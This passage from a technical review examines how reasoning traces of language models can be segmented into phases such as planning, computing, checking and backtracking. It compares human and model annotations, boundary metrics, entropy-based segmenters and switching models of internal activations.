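| Li and colleagues | Sentence | 8 | Kappa 0.83 between GPT-5 and people |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Span chosen by a model | 6 | Kappa 0.89 between people, 0.91–0.92 between the model and each person |
| Yin and colleagues | Span chosen by a model | 8 | Kappa 0.816 between models and people |

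These figures are high, but they are weak evidence that people would cut a trace in the same places. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues gave all their annotators the same units, which one team member had marked beforehand. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues scored only the labels of 1,633 steps, and one team member inspected the cuts in 50 samples. Yin and colleagues report a single kappa that doesn't separate agreement on where spans start and end from agreement on their labels.

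The boundaries that language models choose may be unreliable. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that a model asked to insert step markers into a long trace puts them in different places on different runs, and may change the text as it copies it. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) avoids the copying problem by giving the model the fixed trace and having it generate only the boundary decisions, at one token each, though those decisions may still be wrong.

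### The same text can have different boundaries

Suppose a model restates the problem and then recalls a theorem. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues point out that their scheme labels both steps as remembering, whereas Schoenfeld's labels the first as reading and the second as analysing. A segmentation that cuts between the two steps is therefore correct under Schoenfeld's scheme but wrong under theirs.

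Phases can also contain other phases. Sentence 4 of the counting trace proposes a test, computes 5 + 3 = 8 and compares the result with a list. The sentence as a whole is a check, but its clauses are a plan, a computation and a check, in that order. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), an earlier study that used Schoenfeld's categories, calls one such case "Plan during Verify" and labels paragraphs and sentences separately to handle it. A single sequence of segments can't match the labels at both levels.

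*ReasoningFlow* represents checking and backtracking as links between units, such as one from a result to the plan that starts its verification, not as unit labels. Scoring a segmentation against the eight unit labels alone therefore wouldn't test whether it finds checks.

### How long does a labelled stretch last?

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) report the most detailed span lengths in *Routes of Reasoning*. They divided 330 traces into 78,955 spans, each a sentence or clause, with about 239 per trace. GPT-5.5 read each span in the context of the full trace and labelled it as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. Each token gets the label of its span, which makes the labels easy to compare with a token-level series. The median span is 16 tokens long, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3 and 47, and the longest is 125.

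Phases are somewhat longer than this, because neighbouring spans often have the same function, as sentences 2 and 3 of the counting trace do. Yin and colleagues merge such neighbours before they study the order of actions. The same merging is needed when span labels are used as reference phases, because otherwise the reference will contain boundaries where the function doesn't change.

Even so, a typical span is far shorter than the 128 tokens between forced answers or a 2,048-token smoothing window.

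Wang, Fayyaz and Peng do not report a measure of human agreement. They acknowledge that planning and reflection are hard to tell apart when a sentence contains both a doubt and a proposed check.

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) use a simpler unit, with each non-empty line as one segment. Their main collection has 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, with a median of 330 segments per trace for the 2024 problems and 405 for 2025. Dividing the median trace lengths by these counts gives about 22 words per line. Qwen3-8B itself, with its thinking mode off, labels each line as continue, stall, backtrack or exit and scores how strongly the line backtracks. No human labels exist to check its output against.

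These labels can test whether a method finds backtracking, but planning, computing and checking may all fall under "continue". The backtracking scores also aren't comparable between labelling models. Qwen3.5-9B gave mostly very low or very high scores, so the same threshold selects different degrees of backtracking with each model.

### ReasonOps: labels from sentence openings

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) found the categories in *ReasonOps* without defining them first. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks and took the first three words of each sentence as its opening. They kept the 5,464 openings that occurred in at least 100 traces and at least three benchmarks and used only the 2,000 most common words in the collection. A span starts at a sentence with one of these openings and runs until the next such sentence.

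A small language model converted each opening into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into seven groups, which the researchers call operators:

| Operator | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me verify" |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" |
| Grounding | "I need to", "the question is" |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" |
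| Hypothesizing | "so perhaps", "for example if" |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" |
| Constraining | "we need to", "now we need" |

All seven operators appear in every model. To check that the groups make sense, the researchers gave three language models the name, description and 12 typical openings of each operator and had them classify 350 spans. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 76%, compared with 14% for random guessing. However, the models could do well by matching a span's first words to the listed openings, so the result shows that the openings form recognisable groups but doesn't establish that each group serves a single function.

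Lee, Queen and Zou report a kappa of 0.693 between their clustering and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tried six to eleven clusters and kept seven because it gave the highest kappa. The other cluster counts gave kappas from 0.558 to 0.648, so part of seven's lead may be luck.

The operators also don't match the four phases. Initiating includes both "let me think" and "let me verify", which mixes planning with checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 1,294 backtracking events from graduate-level science questions. It classed 85.4% as local, meaning the reasoning model rechecked one calculation or fact and kept its method. It judged that the model reopened part of the problem in 12.8% and abandoned its strategy in 1.6%. *Apriel-Reasoner* requires a change of course for backtracking, so many of the local events would count as checks under its definition. A backtracking operator nearly always lasts for a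 single span, and a hidden Markov model tends to smooth over such short interruptions.

*ReasonOps* provides labels, and it can also be used instead of confidence signals. It segments a trace by its words, takes less than a millisecond per trace once the list exists, and works when a provider shows the reasoning text without probabilities.

It also carries some information about correctness. Lee, Queen and Zou measured how often a score ranks a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem, where chance is 0.50. A classifier that used only the sequence of operators scored 0.701 on the full trace and 0.664 on the first half. The share of backtracking spans alone scored 0.594, about the same as a count of spans that start with "wait" (0.600). The attempts at each problem come from 12 different models, so the classifier may partly be detecting which model wrote the trace. A related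 classifier that also used the opening phrases identified the correct model 79.9% of the time.

### Scoring the boundaries

A 100-token text might have true boundaries after tokens 30 and 60. One method might cut it at tokens 28 and 75, and another every 10 tokens.

Boundary F1 counts a cut as correct if it lies within a set tolerance of a true boundary, here 5 tokens, and pairs each true boundary with at most one cut. Precision is the share of cuts that are correct, recall is the share of true boundaries found, and

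$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

For cuts at 28 and 75, precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.50. Cutting every 10 tokens makes nine cuts and finds both boundaries, so recall is 1, but precision is 2/9 and F1 is 0.36.

The tolerance and the pairing rule both affect the score. Text Technology Lab's *Evaluation & Metrics*, the documentation for a program that segments reasoning traces, advises researchers to always report the tolerance. The program's main score is a variant of F1 that counts every cut near a true boundary as correct. Under this rule, five cuts at 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 would have perfect precision and score 0.67, although they find only one of the two true boundaries. With one-to-one pairing, they would score 0.29.

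$P_k$ needs no tolerance. It takes every pair of tokens $k$ positions apart and asks whether the two tokens belong to the same segment:

$$P_k=\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{same}_{\text{ref}}(i,i+k)\neq\text{same}_{\text{pred}}(i,i+k)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the length of the text, and each term is 1 when the reference and the prediction disagree. A lower $P_k$ is better. The usual $k$ is half the average length of a reference segment, here 17 tokens, which gives 83 pairs. The near miss at 28 causes 4 disagreements and the bad miss at 75 causes 30, so $P_k$ is 34/83 = 0.41.

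WindowDiff uses the same pairs but compares the number of boundaries between the two tokens:

$$\text{WindowDiff}=\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[b_{\text{ref}}(i,i+k)\neq b_{\text{pred}}(i,i+k)\bigr].$$

WindowDiff is stricter than $P_k$ about extra boundaries because it compares the number of boundaries between two tokens. If the reference has one and the prediction has two, WindowDiff counts an error, but $P_k$ does not because the tokens lie in different segments either way.

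Normalised mutual information compares two ways of sorting the same tokens into groups. Write $U$ for the reference group of a randomly chosen token and $V$ for its predicted group. Then

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{2\,\bigl[H(U)+H(V)-H(U,V)\bigr]}{H(U)+H(V)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the group sizes, not of the model's next-token probabilities. (Some researchers normalise differently.) NMI is 1 if the groupings are identical and 0 if one tells you nothing about the other. The groups don't need matching names, so NMI suits hidden Markov models, whose states have none. The calculation simply pairs each token's state with its phase.

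In the example, each segment is its own group:

| Cuts | F1 (higher is better) | $P_k$ (lower is better) | WindowDiff (lower is better) | NMI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 75 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Every 10 tokens | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 33 and 67 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| None | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

Cutting every 10 tokens makes seven cuts too many, but its NMI is almost the same as that of the two-cut prediction. Because NMI penalizes extra cuts so little, it can also be misleadingly high for a hidden Markov model with many states.

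### What a score has to beat

The cuts at 33 and 67 divide the text into thirds regardless of its content. They equal the first method's F1 and beat it on the other three measures. Making no cuts at all matches the first method's $P_k$ and WindowDiff. An F1 of 0.50 therefore means little unless it is compared with the F1 of the same number of evenly spaced cuts. Two cuts at random positions would average an F1 of 0.21, so a method can score far above random and still do no better than evenly spaced cuts.

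*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can change how good a segmentation looks. A coding agent announces each new hypothesis about the cause of a problem, and these announcements mark the boundaries. Wei removed them from 13 records and tried to recover the boundaries from the commands and their output alone. Wei's 62 marks matched 24 of 40 boundaries within one step, compared with 11.5 for random marks. F1 was 0.47 against 0.23, a clear success. But $P_k$, where lower is better, was 0.452 against 0.488, hardly better than random, because it penalises the extra marks. The result is suggestive at best, because Wei chose the count of matches as the main statistic after seeing these scores and also knew how the agent defined a boundary.

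In another of Wei's tests, a language model had to match each block of the agent's actions to the hypothesis behind it. It was right 49.5% of the time when the blocks followed the announced boundaries and 43.1% of the time when they were equal in length. Chance was 20.8%, so equal-length blocks achieved more than three quarters of the gain over chance that the announced boundaries did.

Another obvious baseline is to cut traces at the blank lines between paragraphs. *Reasoning Jury* notes that the vast majority of published work does this, and Text Technology Lab's *RTNewLine (Paragraph-based segmentation via blank lines)* offers it as a minimal baseline. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* defends the practice, arguing that paragraphs often coincide with a change of subgoal, but concedes that few studies have tested it directly. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning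 Traces for Hard Math Problems* points out that line breaks can split a sentence that runs over several lines or leave several steps together on one line.

Splitting traces at words such as "wait" and "now" is a stronger baseline. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a word list's segmentation of 545 traces from a single model with GPT-5 Mini's. It found that 91.5% of the word list's segments matched GPT-5 Mini's, and nearly all the rest were too long. The two segmentations weren't independent, because GPT-5 Mini had helped choose the words. Each model also needs its own list.

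A word list is less accurate at identifying the type of work in a span. In the labels that Wang, Fayyaz and Peng collected, 29% of reflection spans contain no expression of doubt, and 13% of execution spans do contain one. If execution spans were three times as common as reflection spans, a list of doubt words would find 71 of every 100 reflection spans and wrongly flag 39 of every 300 execution spans, for an F1 of about 0.68. A confidence-based method has to beat that score to improve on a word list.

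### How imperfect labels limit a score

A labeller that gets most sentences right can still get many boundaries wrong. For example, 100 sentences that form 20 phases of five sentences each have 19 true boundaries. Suppose a labeller is right about 86 of the sentences, which is roughly GPT-5's rate of agreement with people. If each of the 14 errors falls in the middle of a different phase, it adds two false boundaries, one on either side, so the reference has 47 boundaries. A perfect segmentation would find only the 19 real ones and score an F1 of 0.58. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a segmentation is bad, though this example is close to the worst case, since an error at the edge of a phase may only shift a boundary by one sentence.

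A high score can also mislead if the method and the labels share a bias. Token confidence drops at words like "Wait", and *ReasonOps* starts a backtracking span at the same words. A confidence method could therefore match those labels well just by detecting the words, whether or not the model changed what it was doing. Labels from a language model that reads the whole trace reduce this risk, but wording may sway that model too. During their pilot, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng had to revise their instructions to stop GPT-5.5 from labelling a span as reflection because of its opening words alone.

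## How well do confidence segments match the phases?

Confidence segments probably don't match the phases well, though the evidence is indirect. No published test appears to segment reasoning traces by token entropy, token confidence or surprisal, or with a hidden Markov model fitted to such a series, and score the result against labelled phases. The indirect evidence comes from software that cuts traces where entropy falls, a training method that cuts them where entropy peaks, measurements of entropy at particular kinds of token, and a calculation of how large a shift a detector can find. Together, these suggest that confidence segments would miss most short phases and would rarely separate checking from computing.

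Researchers have run such tests on methods that read the text. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) trained a small classifier on 2,847 DeepSeek-R1 traces in which people had marked the step boundaries. The classifier had an F1 of 0.942 on 412 further traces from the same collection of factual questions. *SafeRBench* (2025), a safety benchmark, used 200 traces that three experts had segmented. On those traces, a boundary detector built on BERT, an older language model, had an F1 of only 0.412, while GPT-4o and an open 72-billion-parameter model did much better. Reading the text therefore doesn't guarantee good boundaries.

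A similar test of confidence segments would need little new work because Wang, Fayyaz and Peng have already labelled every token in 330 traces. Anyone with the reasoning model's probabilities at those tokens could segment the confidence series and compare the cuts with the labels, sentence boundaries and a word list.

### How RT-SEG cuts a trace

*RT-SEG* is a Python package from Text Technology Lab with more than a dozen interchangeable segmentation engines, five of which use a language model's probabilities. Text Technology Lab's *RTLLMEntropy (Entropy-based boundary detection)* describes the one that uses entropy:

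1. A second model, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rereads the finished trace. At each position, the program records the entropy of the model's prediction and then feeds it the token that the trace actually contains.
2. At every full stop, exclamation mark, question mark and line break, the program takes the mean entropy of the next 30 tokens and subtracts the mean of the previous 30.
3. It rescales these differences so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
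4. It finds the 10th percentile of the rescaled differences and cuts the trace wherever a difference is below it.
5. It returns the segments, each with the label "UNK", for unknown.

Suppose a trace has ten punctuation marks, and entropy changes across them by +0.40, −0.05, +0.10, −0.35, 0, +0.05, −0.10, +0.20, −0.15 and −0.10 nats. The engine makes one cut, at the fourth mark, where entropy falls the most. The larger rise at the first mark doesn't produce a cut. If a model's entropy falls when it moves from planning to computing and rises when it starts expressing doubt about its work, the engine can find the first boundary but not the second.

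The percentile also fixes the number of cuts in advance. If all ten changes were a hundred times smaller, the engine would still cut at the fourth mark, because rescaling doesn't affect their order. A trace with no phases and a trace whose phase changed at every sentence would both get cuts at about a tenth of their punctuation marks.

If each sentence has one mark, this means about 14 cuts in a trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the average length of the traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected. The segments would average 280 tokens, more than twice the length of the longest span in Wang, Fayyaz and Peng's labels. If phases lasted two sentences on average, the trace would have 71 true boundaries. Even if all 14 cuts were correct, recall would be 20% and F1 0.33. A higher percentile would give more cuts, but the user would have to know how many cuts to ask for.

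The windows are also long compared with the spans. A typical span of 16 tokens fills just over half of a 30-token window, so the text after it dilutes any change in entropy. The series also reflects the uncertainty of the second model, which stores at most 512 tokens of context by default, so a result repeated from much earlier in the trace may be harder for it to predict than for the original model.

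Several other engines change only one part of this procedure. *RTLLMSurprisal (Surprisal-shift boundary detection)* uses the surprisal of the actual tokens and 15-token windows. *RTLLMFlatnessBreak (Flatness-break segmentation in surprisal)* also divides each change by the spread of surprisal in the earlier window, so a drop counts for more after a steady stretch. Both keep the percentile rule and mark only drops. *RTLLMForcedDecoderBased (Forced-decoding with separator-token competition)* instead compares the probability of the actual next token with that of a separator marker and cuts where the marker becomes relatively likely.

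Two text-based engines are natural comparisons for the entropy engine. *RTRuleRegex (Heuristic segmentation via discourse marker patterns)* starts a new segment at any sentence or clause that contains a marker such as "therefore", "but", "wait" or "next", and its documentation describes it as a strong baseline. *RTZeroShotSeqClassification (Zero-shot schema labeling + segmentation)* uses a language model to label each unit, then merges neighbours with the same label into one named segment. Text Technology Lab's documentation explains in detail how to score all these engines but gives no scores, so it offers no evidence that the entropy engine segments better than marker-word rules.

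### EntroCoT: entropy peaks as cutting points

Other methods look for single uncertain tokens instead of a change in the average. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) places boundaries where the log-probability of the sampled token reaches a local minimum, and argues that more continuations are plausible at the start of a new segment. Its training method can use this rule, but by default it splits the text using a list of keywords. *TRACES* (2026) warns that entropy-based segmentation often splits a single step between its equations.

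*EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of this idea. Its goal is to filter two large training datasets, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, by removing worked solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The method runs DeepSeek-R1 over each solution to find the tokens with the highest entropy, estimated from the five most likely candidates. It then divides the solution into equal thirds and allocates five segments among them, giving more to the thirds with more high-entropy tokens. Within each third, it cuts at high-entropy tokens that are far apart.

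A smaller model then continues the solution eight times from each cut. The program keeps the solution only if the share of correct answers never falls from one cut to the next. Finally, Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tune two models on the solutions that remain and measure their accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training data | Llama, MetaMathQA | Llama, NuminaMath | Qwen, MetaMathQA | Qwen, NuminaMath | Mean |
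|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 25.94% | 32.48% | 25.18% | 40.88% | 31.1% |
| Filtered, random cuts | 24.62% | 33.13% | 25.33% | 40.67% | 30.9% |
| Filtered, entropy cuts without spacing | 25.49% | 32.78% | 25.39% | 39.20% | 30.7% |
| Filtered, entropy cuts with spacing | 28.25% | 35.19% | 27.58% | 46.05% | 34.3% |

Li, Wang and colleagues call entropy-guided segmentation the key driver of the gain, but the table gives little support for that. Entropy cuts did no better than random ones until they were also spread out. The experiment doesn't include evenly spaced cuts that ignore entropy, so it can't show whether spacing alone is enough. The filtered data sets also differ in size. On NuminaMath, random cuts kept 515,000 solutions, unspaced entropy cuts 395,000 and the full method 480,000.

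The filter is also noisy. A solution with a true 50% chance of success at all four cuts would fail the test about 89% of the time from sampling noise alone.

None of this tests whether the cuts match phases. Every solution gets five segments, no matter how many kinds of work it contains. A cut counts as useful if it improves the training data, and a cut in the middle of a calculation could do that.

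### How small a shift can a detector find?

The CUSUM delay formula gives a rough idea of what is detectable. If the noise is normal and independent, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations provides $\delta^2/2$ nats of evidence per token. With at most one false alarm per 1,000 tokens on average, the expected delay is

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\delta^2/2}=\frac{13.8}{\delta^2}\ \text{tokens}.$$

| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay, independent noise | Delay, correlated noise | Shortest phase PELT would separate, independent noise |
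|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 tokens | 10 tokens | 4 tokens |
| 1 | 14 tokens | 41 tokens | 17 tokens |
| 0.5 | 55 tokens | 166 tokens | 67 tokens |
| 0.25 | 221 tokens | 663 tokens | 267 tokens |

Half of the spans that Wang, Fayyaz and Peng labelled are at most 16 tokens long, and 95% are at most 47. The alarm for a shift of one standard deviation would therefore come near the end of a typical span, and the alarm for a shift half that size would come after nearly every span had ended. Phases that join two or three neighbouring spans last longer, perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which is long enough to detect the larger shift but not the smaller one.

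These delays are somewhat pessimistic, because a threshold of $\ln 1000$ makes false alarms rarer than required. Tuning the threshold by simulation to allow exactly one false alarm per 1,000 tokens would shorten the delays to about 10 tokens for the larger shift and 31 for the smaller. Without that tuning, the formula still gives delays of 9 and 37 tokens even if ten times as many false alarms are allowed.

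Correlated noise slows detection because neighbouring values partly repeat each other. The third column of the table assumes that each token's deviation from the average has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. For a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours, the delay grows by a factor of $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 3 here, even for a detector that models the correlation correctly. Ordinary CUSUM, which ignores the correlation, would also raise more false alarms than intended.

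The main advantage of offline methods is that they locate changes more accurately. When segments are long, they place a cut within a few tokens of the change on average for a shift of one standard deviation, and within about a dozen for a shift of half that size. But a short phase still needs enough evidence to justify its own segment. In a trace of 4,208 tokens, the Bayesian information criterion adds a penalty of $\ln 4208 = 8.3$ per cut, and isolating a phase takes two cuts. Each token in the phase lowers the criterion by about $\delta^2$, which gives the minimum lengths in the last column.

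A hidden Markov model can do better if it has learned from many traces that phases are short. If states last 16 tokens on average, switching to another state and back lowers a path's log probability by $2\ln 15 = 5.4$ nats compared with staying. The most probable path then includes phases of about 11 tokens when confidence shifts by one standard deviation, and about 43 tokens when it shifts by half of one. This only works if the model has the right states, which it may not with only one value per token.

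### How large are the shifts likely to be?

To apply these delays, one would need the mean and spread of token entropy in each phase, and nobody seems to have published them. A simpler series gives some sense of scale. In the AIME traces of Wang, Yu and colleagues, 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats. Suppose a detector records only whether each token is above that level, and tokens are independent. If a new phase changes the share of uncertain tokens, the delay at one false alarm per 1,000 tokens is as follows:

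| Share of uncertain tokens after the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31 tokens |
| 10% | 188 tokens |
| 30% | 245 tokens |
| 40% | 66 tokens |
| 60% | 18 tokens |

A detector that used the full entropy values could be faster. Still, a new phase would have to triple the share of uncertain tokens to be detected within about a sentence. The share can't fall far, because only 20% of tokens are uncertain to begin with. Even if the model moved to a calculation with no uncertain tokens, the alarm would take 31 tokens.

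Looking for single peaks avoids the wait but produces too many candidates. At 16 tokens per span, 1,000 tokens contain about 62 spans, and about 200 of those tokens are above 0.672 nats. Even if every span began with one of these 200 tokens, only about 31% of them would mark the start of a span. The share marking a new phase would be even lower, because many neighbouring spans belong to the same phase.

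### The end of thinking as an easy case

Annotators don't need to label the end of the thinking, because a special token marks it. Researchers can therefore compare the location of a change in confidence with the exact position of this boundary. The boundary should also be easy to detect, because the text changes from exploration to a tidy statement of the result.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared the thinking and the answer in responses from five models on four mathematics benchmarks. The share of tokens with a log-probability above the average for the whole response was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the thinking.

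If 75% of the thinking tokens are above the average and the differences are in percentage points, the share in the answer is between 78% and 95%. With one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, a detector that used only this share would need about 48 tokens to detect the largest difference and about 2,800 to detect the smallest. In an answer of a few hundred tokens, it would easily find the largest difference but could easily miss the smallest, even though the two kinds of text look quite different to a reader.

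The comparison also doesn't show that confidence changes at the boundary itself. Each share is an average over the whole thinking or answer section, so a slow rise in confidence during the thinking could produce the same difference. Zeng and colleagues didn't run a detector to see where it would place a boundary.

### Planning: more peaks, but mostly elsewhere

Planning should raise token entropy, because a model choosing what to do next usually has several reasonable options. This expectation has the best support of the four. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, solve problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They used a simple automatic rule to classify tokens as planning or execution. Planning tokens made up 1.89% of all tokens but 15.75% of the highest-entropy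 1%, about eight times their overall share.

Planning tokens are strongly associated with the highest peaks, but the peaks are a poor way to detect them. About 84% of the highest peaks were not planning tokens. The planning tokens among the peaks made up 0.16% of the text (15.75% of the top 1%), which is only about 8% of all planning tokens. A lower threshold finds more planning tokens but also produces more false positives, as in Wang, Xu and colleagues' comparison with the top 30% of tokens.

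Position in the response may explain part of the association. Shen and colleagues also compared the small model's predictions with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger reasoning model. The largest disagreements overlapped heavily with the small model's entropy peaks and were most common about 5% of the way through a response. A rule that labeled the opening of every response "planning" might find many of the same places. It would miss plans that the model makes later, after an approach fails, and those may matter more to a monitor.

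### Computing: low entropy with interruptions

Computing should have low entropy, at least in mathematics. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* found that number tokens are easy to predict. Earlier lines also often determine the whole result. A long calculation is probably the easiest phase to recognise from its average entropy.

A calculation would rarely appear as one unbroken stretch, though, because entropy can rise at the start of each new line or sentence, where the model chooses how to continue. This fits the warning in *TRACES* about cuts between equations. A method that cuts at peaks would split the calculation, while one that tracks the average would keep it together but respond slowly. In the simplified series above, a calculation with no uncertain tokens still had to last about 31 tokens to trigger the alarm, and sentence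 2 of the counting trace is shorter than that.

Low entropy doesn't identify computing either, because the model can also predict the next token easily when it copies an equation, finishes a stock phrase or restates the question. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng gave GPT-5.5 the full trace each time it assigned a label because the same equation may be newly derived, recalled as a fact or repeated from an earlier step. A confidence series measures only how predictable the equation was.

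### Checking: mostly computing again

A check often begins with an uncertain choice, because the model could instead have continued or stopped. The rest of the check may be almost entirely arithmetic. In sentence 4 of the counting trace, token entropy would probably rise for a few words while the model proposes the test, then fall to the level of sentence 3. A segmentation method could detect the short rise, but the longer part of the check would look like computing.

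A repeated calculation should be more predictable than the original because the model can copy the earlier result, but this difference is unlikely to help much in telling checking from calculation. If the digits had an entropy of 0.02 nats the first time, their entropy can fall by at most 0.02 nats the second time. Checks that use a new method wouldn't show even this difference.

No published work seems to directly compare token entropy in checking and computing, so this judgement rests on how models produce the two kinds of text. The judgement would be wrong if models were noticeably less certain throughout a check, for example because they might find an error at any point. Answer entropy could help only with checks of the final result, which usually come after the model has an answer.

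### Backtracking: a brief spike shared with checking

Backtracking should be easiest to see at its first word, because the model could either continue or turn back there, and words such as "wait" have high average entropy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) builds this expectation into a mathematical model in which uncertain tokens can lead to verification or backtracking. It supports this by reporting that longer correct solutions have higher entropy than the shortest correct solution to the same problem. This result is consistent with the assumption but doesn't show whether the extra entropy occurs just before the model turns back.

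Models aren't always uncertain about the first word of a new phase. Zeng and colleagues examined four uses of "Wait" in a single trace. The first two, at tokens 54 and 103, had log-probabilities 0.47 and 0.22 standard deviations above the trace's average. The other two, at tokens 575 and 1,273, were 3.87 and 4.13 standard deviations below it. A detector that looks for drops in confidence would find only the last two, although the first "Wait" began a check that uncovered a misreading of the problem. Four words from one trace are too few to show how often confidence varies this much.

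The confidence series after the first word doesn't identify backtracking either, because it should resemble planning if the model chooses a new method and computing if it recalculates something. The opening spike could equally belong to a check that confirms the old result. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng's labels can't show how often backtracking and such checks differ, because their "reflection" category covers both checking existing work and revising it.

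## Do models of internal activations find the phases?

Researchers who fit switching models to a network's internal activations find states that help predict later activations, but they haven't shown that these states are phases such as planning or checking. In the most direct test, the states and phases barely matched. Classifiers trained on labelled sentences appear to identify phases much better, so activations probably contain information about phases that methods without labels miss.

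Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its next-token probabilities. Most of the work below uses the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand long, that each layer adds to. The network computes the next-token probabilities from the final version of this list, so token entropy can't contain information about the phase that the list lacks. If phases don't form distinct states in the activations, they probably don't in a single confidence value either. But researchers usually compress activations before looking for states, which weakens this argument because compression may discard information that entropy retains.

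### Four states in short answers

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final-layer activations at the end of each sentence, using eight models and seven benchmarks. They compressed the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Forty directions accounted for about half the variance.

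They then chose the states in three steps:

1. They fitted one linear rule that predicts the next sentence's activations from the current ones. It had an $R^2$ of 0.51, meaning that it explained 51% of the variance.
2. The rule's errors formed several clusters, so they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the errors. AIC and BIC favoured four.
3. They used four states in a switching linear dynamical system, with a separate linear rule for each. On new traces, $R^2$ rose to 0.68.

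This procedure used no phase labels. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the states represent phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops, but these names are interpretations.

The states could also reflect differences between models or benchmarks, because Carson and Reisizadeh estimated the system from all 40,000 transitions between sentences. In a transfer test, a system fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on the same model with a different task, and 0.48 on a different model with the same task. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed transitions in which the activations changed only a little, which makes the remaining series look more abrupt.

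The traces were also short. About 9,800 traces produced the 40,000 transitions, so each had roughly five sentences, compared with an average of 144 in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected. The models were mostly chat and instruction-tuned ones from before long reasoning traces became common.

Much of the system's predictive power came from its continuous part. In a separate comparison, the full system had an $R^2$ of 0.74, and a version with one state had 0.58. A version that kept all four states but replaced each linear rule with a constant step had 0.35.

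The states had a clearer meaning in a second experiment, in which Carson and Reisizadeh exposed two models to misinformation over about 50 sentences and repeatedly measured whether each model would call the false claim true. The scores clustered near zero and one, so the researchers used three states: factual, uncertain and misinformed. The fitted system predicted the final belief with 88% accuracy for one model and 85% for the other. However, these states track the model's belief, so moving between them is closer to settling on an answer than to changing phase.

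### Almost no match in the direct test

*Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, written by Gupta and Kumar for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares the states with phases directly. They fitted switching linear dynamical systems to 997 traces on competition mathematics problems, using layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The normalised mutual information between the states and the phases was at most 0.005 in every condition they tried.

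An NMI of 0.005 is very close to no match. If there were four equally common phases and four equally common states, someone could guess the phase correctly from the state about 30% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The states instead followed position in the trace and token type. Gupta and Kumar report a chi-squared statistic of 2,343 for position. A value that large leaves no doubt that the association exists, but it doesn't show how strong the association is, because the statistic grows with the number of observations. With four states and four position bands, 2,343 could mean a moderate association in 5,000 observations or a weak one in 100,000.

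Activations changed only slightly at phase boundaries. They shifted by 0.293 standard deviations along the second PCA direction. If two normal distributions are that far apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds one from the lower only 58% of the time.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process without discrete phases, but their explanation for the poor match weakens this conclusion. They found no relationship between the PCA directions and the directions that best separate phases, and argue that standard compression therefore discards the phase signal. If so, the poor match is stronger evidence of a problem with the compression than of a lack of phases in the network. Unreliable phase labels could also lower the NMI.

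Activations in the same model can change abruptly. The draft case study *reasoning residual stream shift* found that, at many layers, a linear boundary separates the activations of reasoning tokens from those of answer tokens. Along one direction, the activations change sign sharply where the answer begins. This change marks the end of the reasoning trace rather than a phase within it.

### Do reasoning models stay in a state for longer?

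In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning, on three sets of mathematics problems and one general-knowledge benchmark. They took the activations at the last token of each sentence and compressed them with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains a small network to place related observations close together. They then fitted a switching system and chose the number of states by BIC.

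Persistence is the share of adjacent sentence pairs in which both sentences are in the same state. The transition measure is the average distance between each state's transition probabilities and a uniform distribution over all states. Harrasse and colleagues present the rise in the transition measure as their most consistent finding and interpret it as "more differentiated transition structure".

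| Model family | States in use, base → reasoning | Persistence, base → reasoning | Transition measure, base → reasoning | Measure expected if switches have no preferred target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
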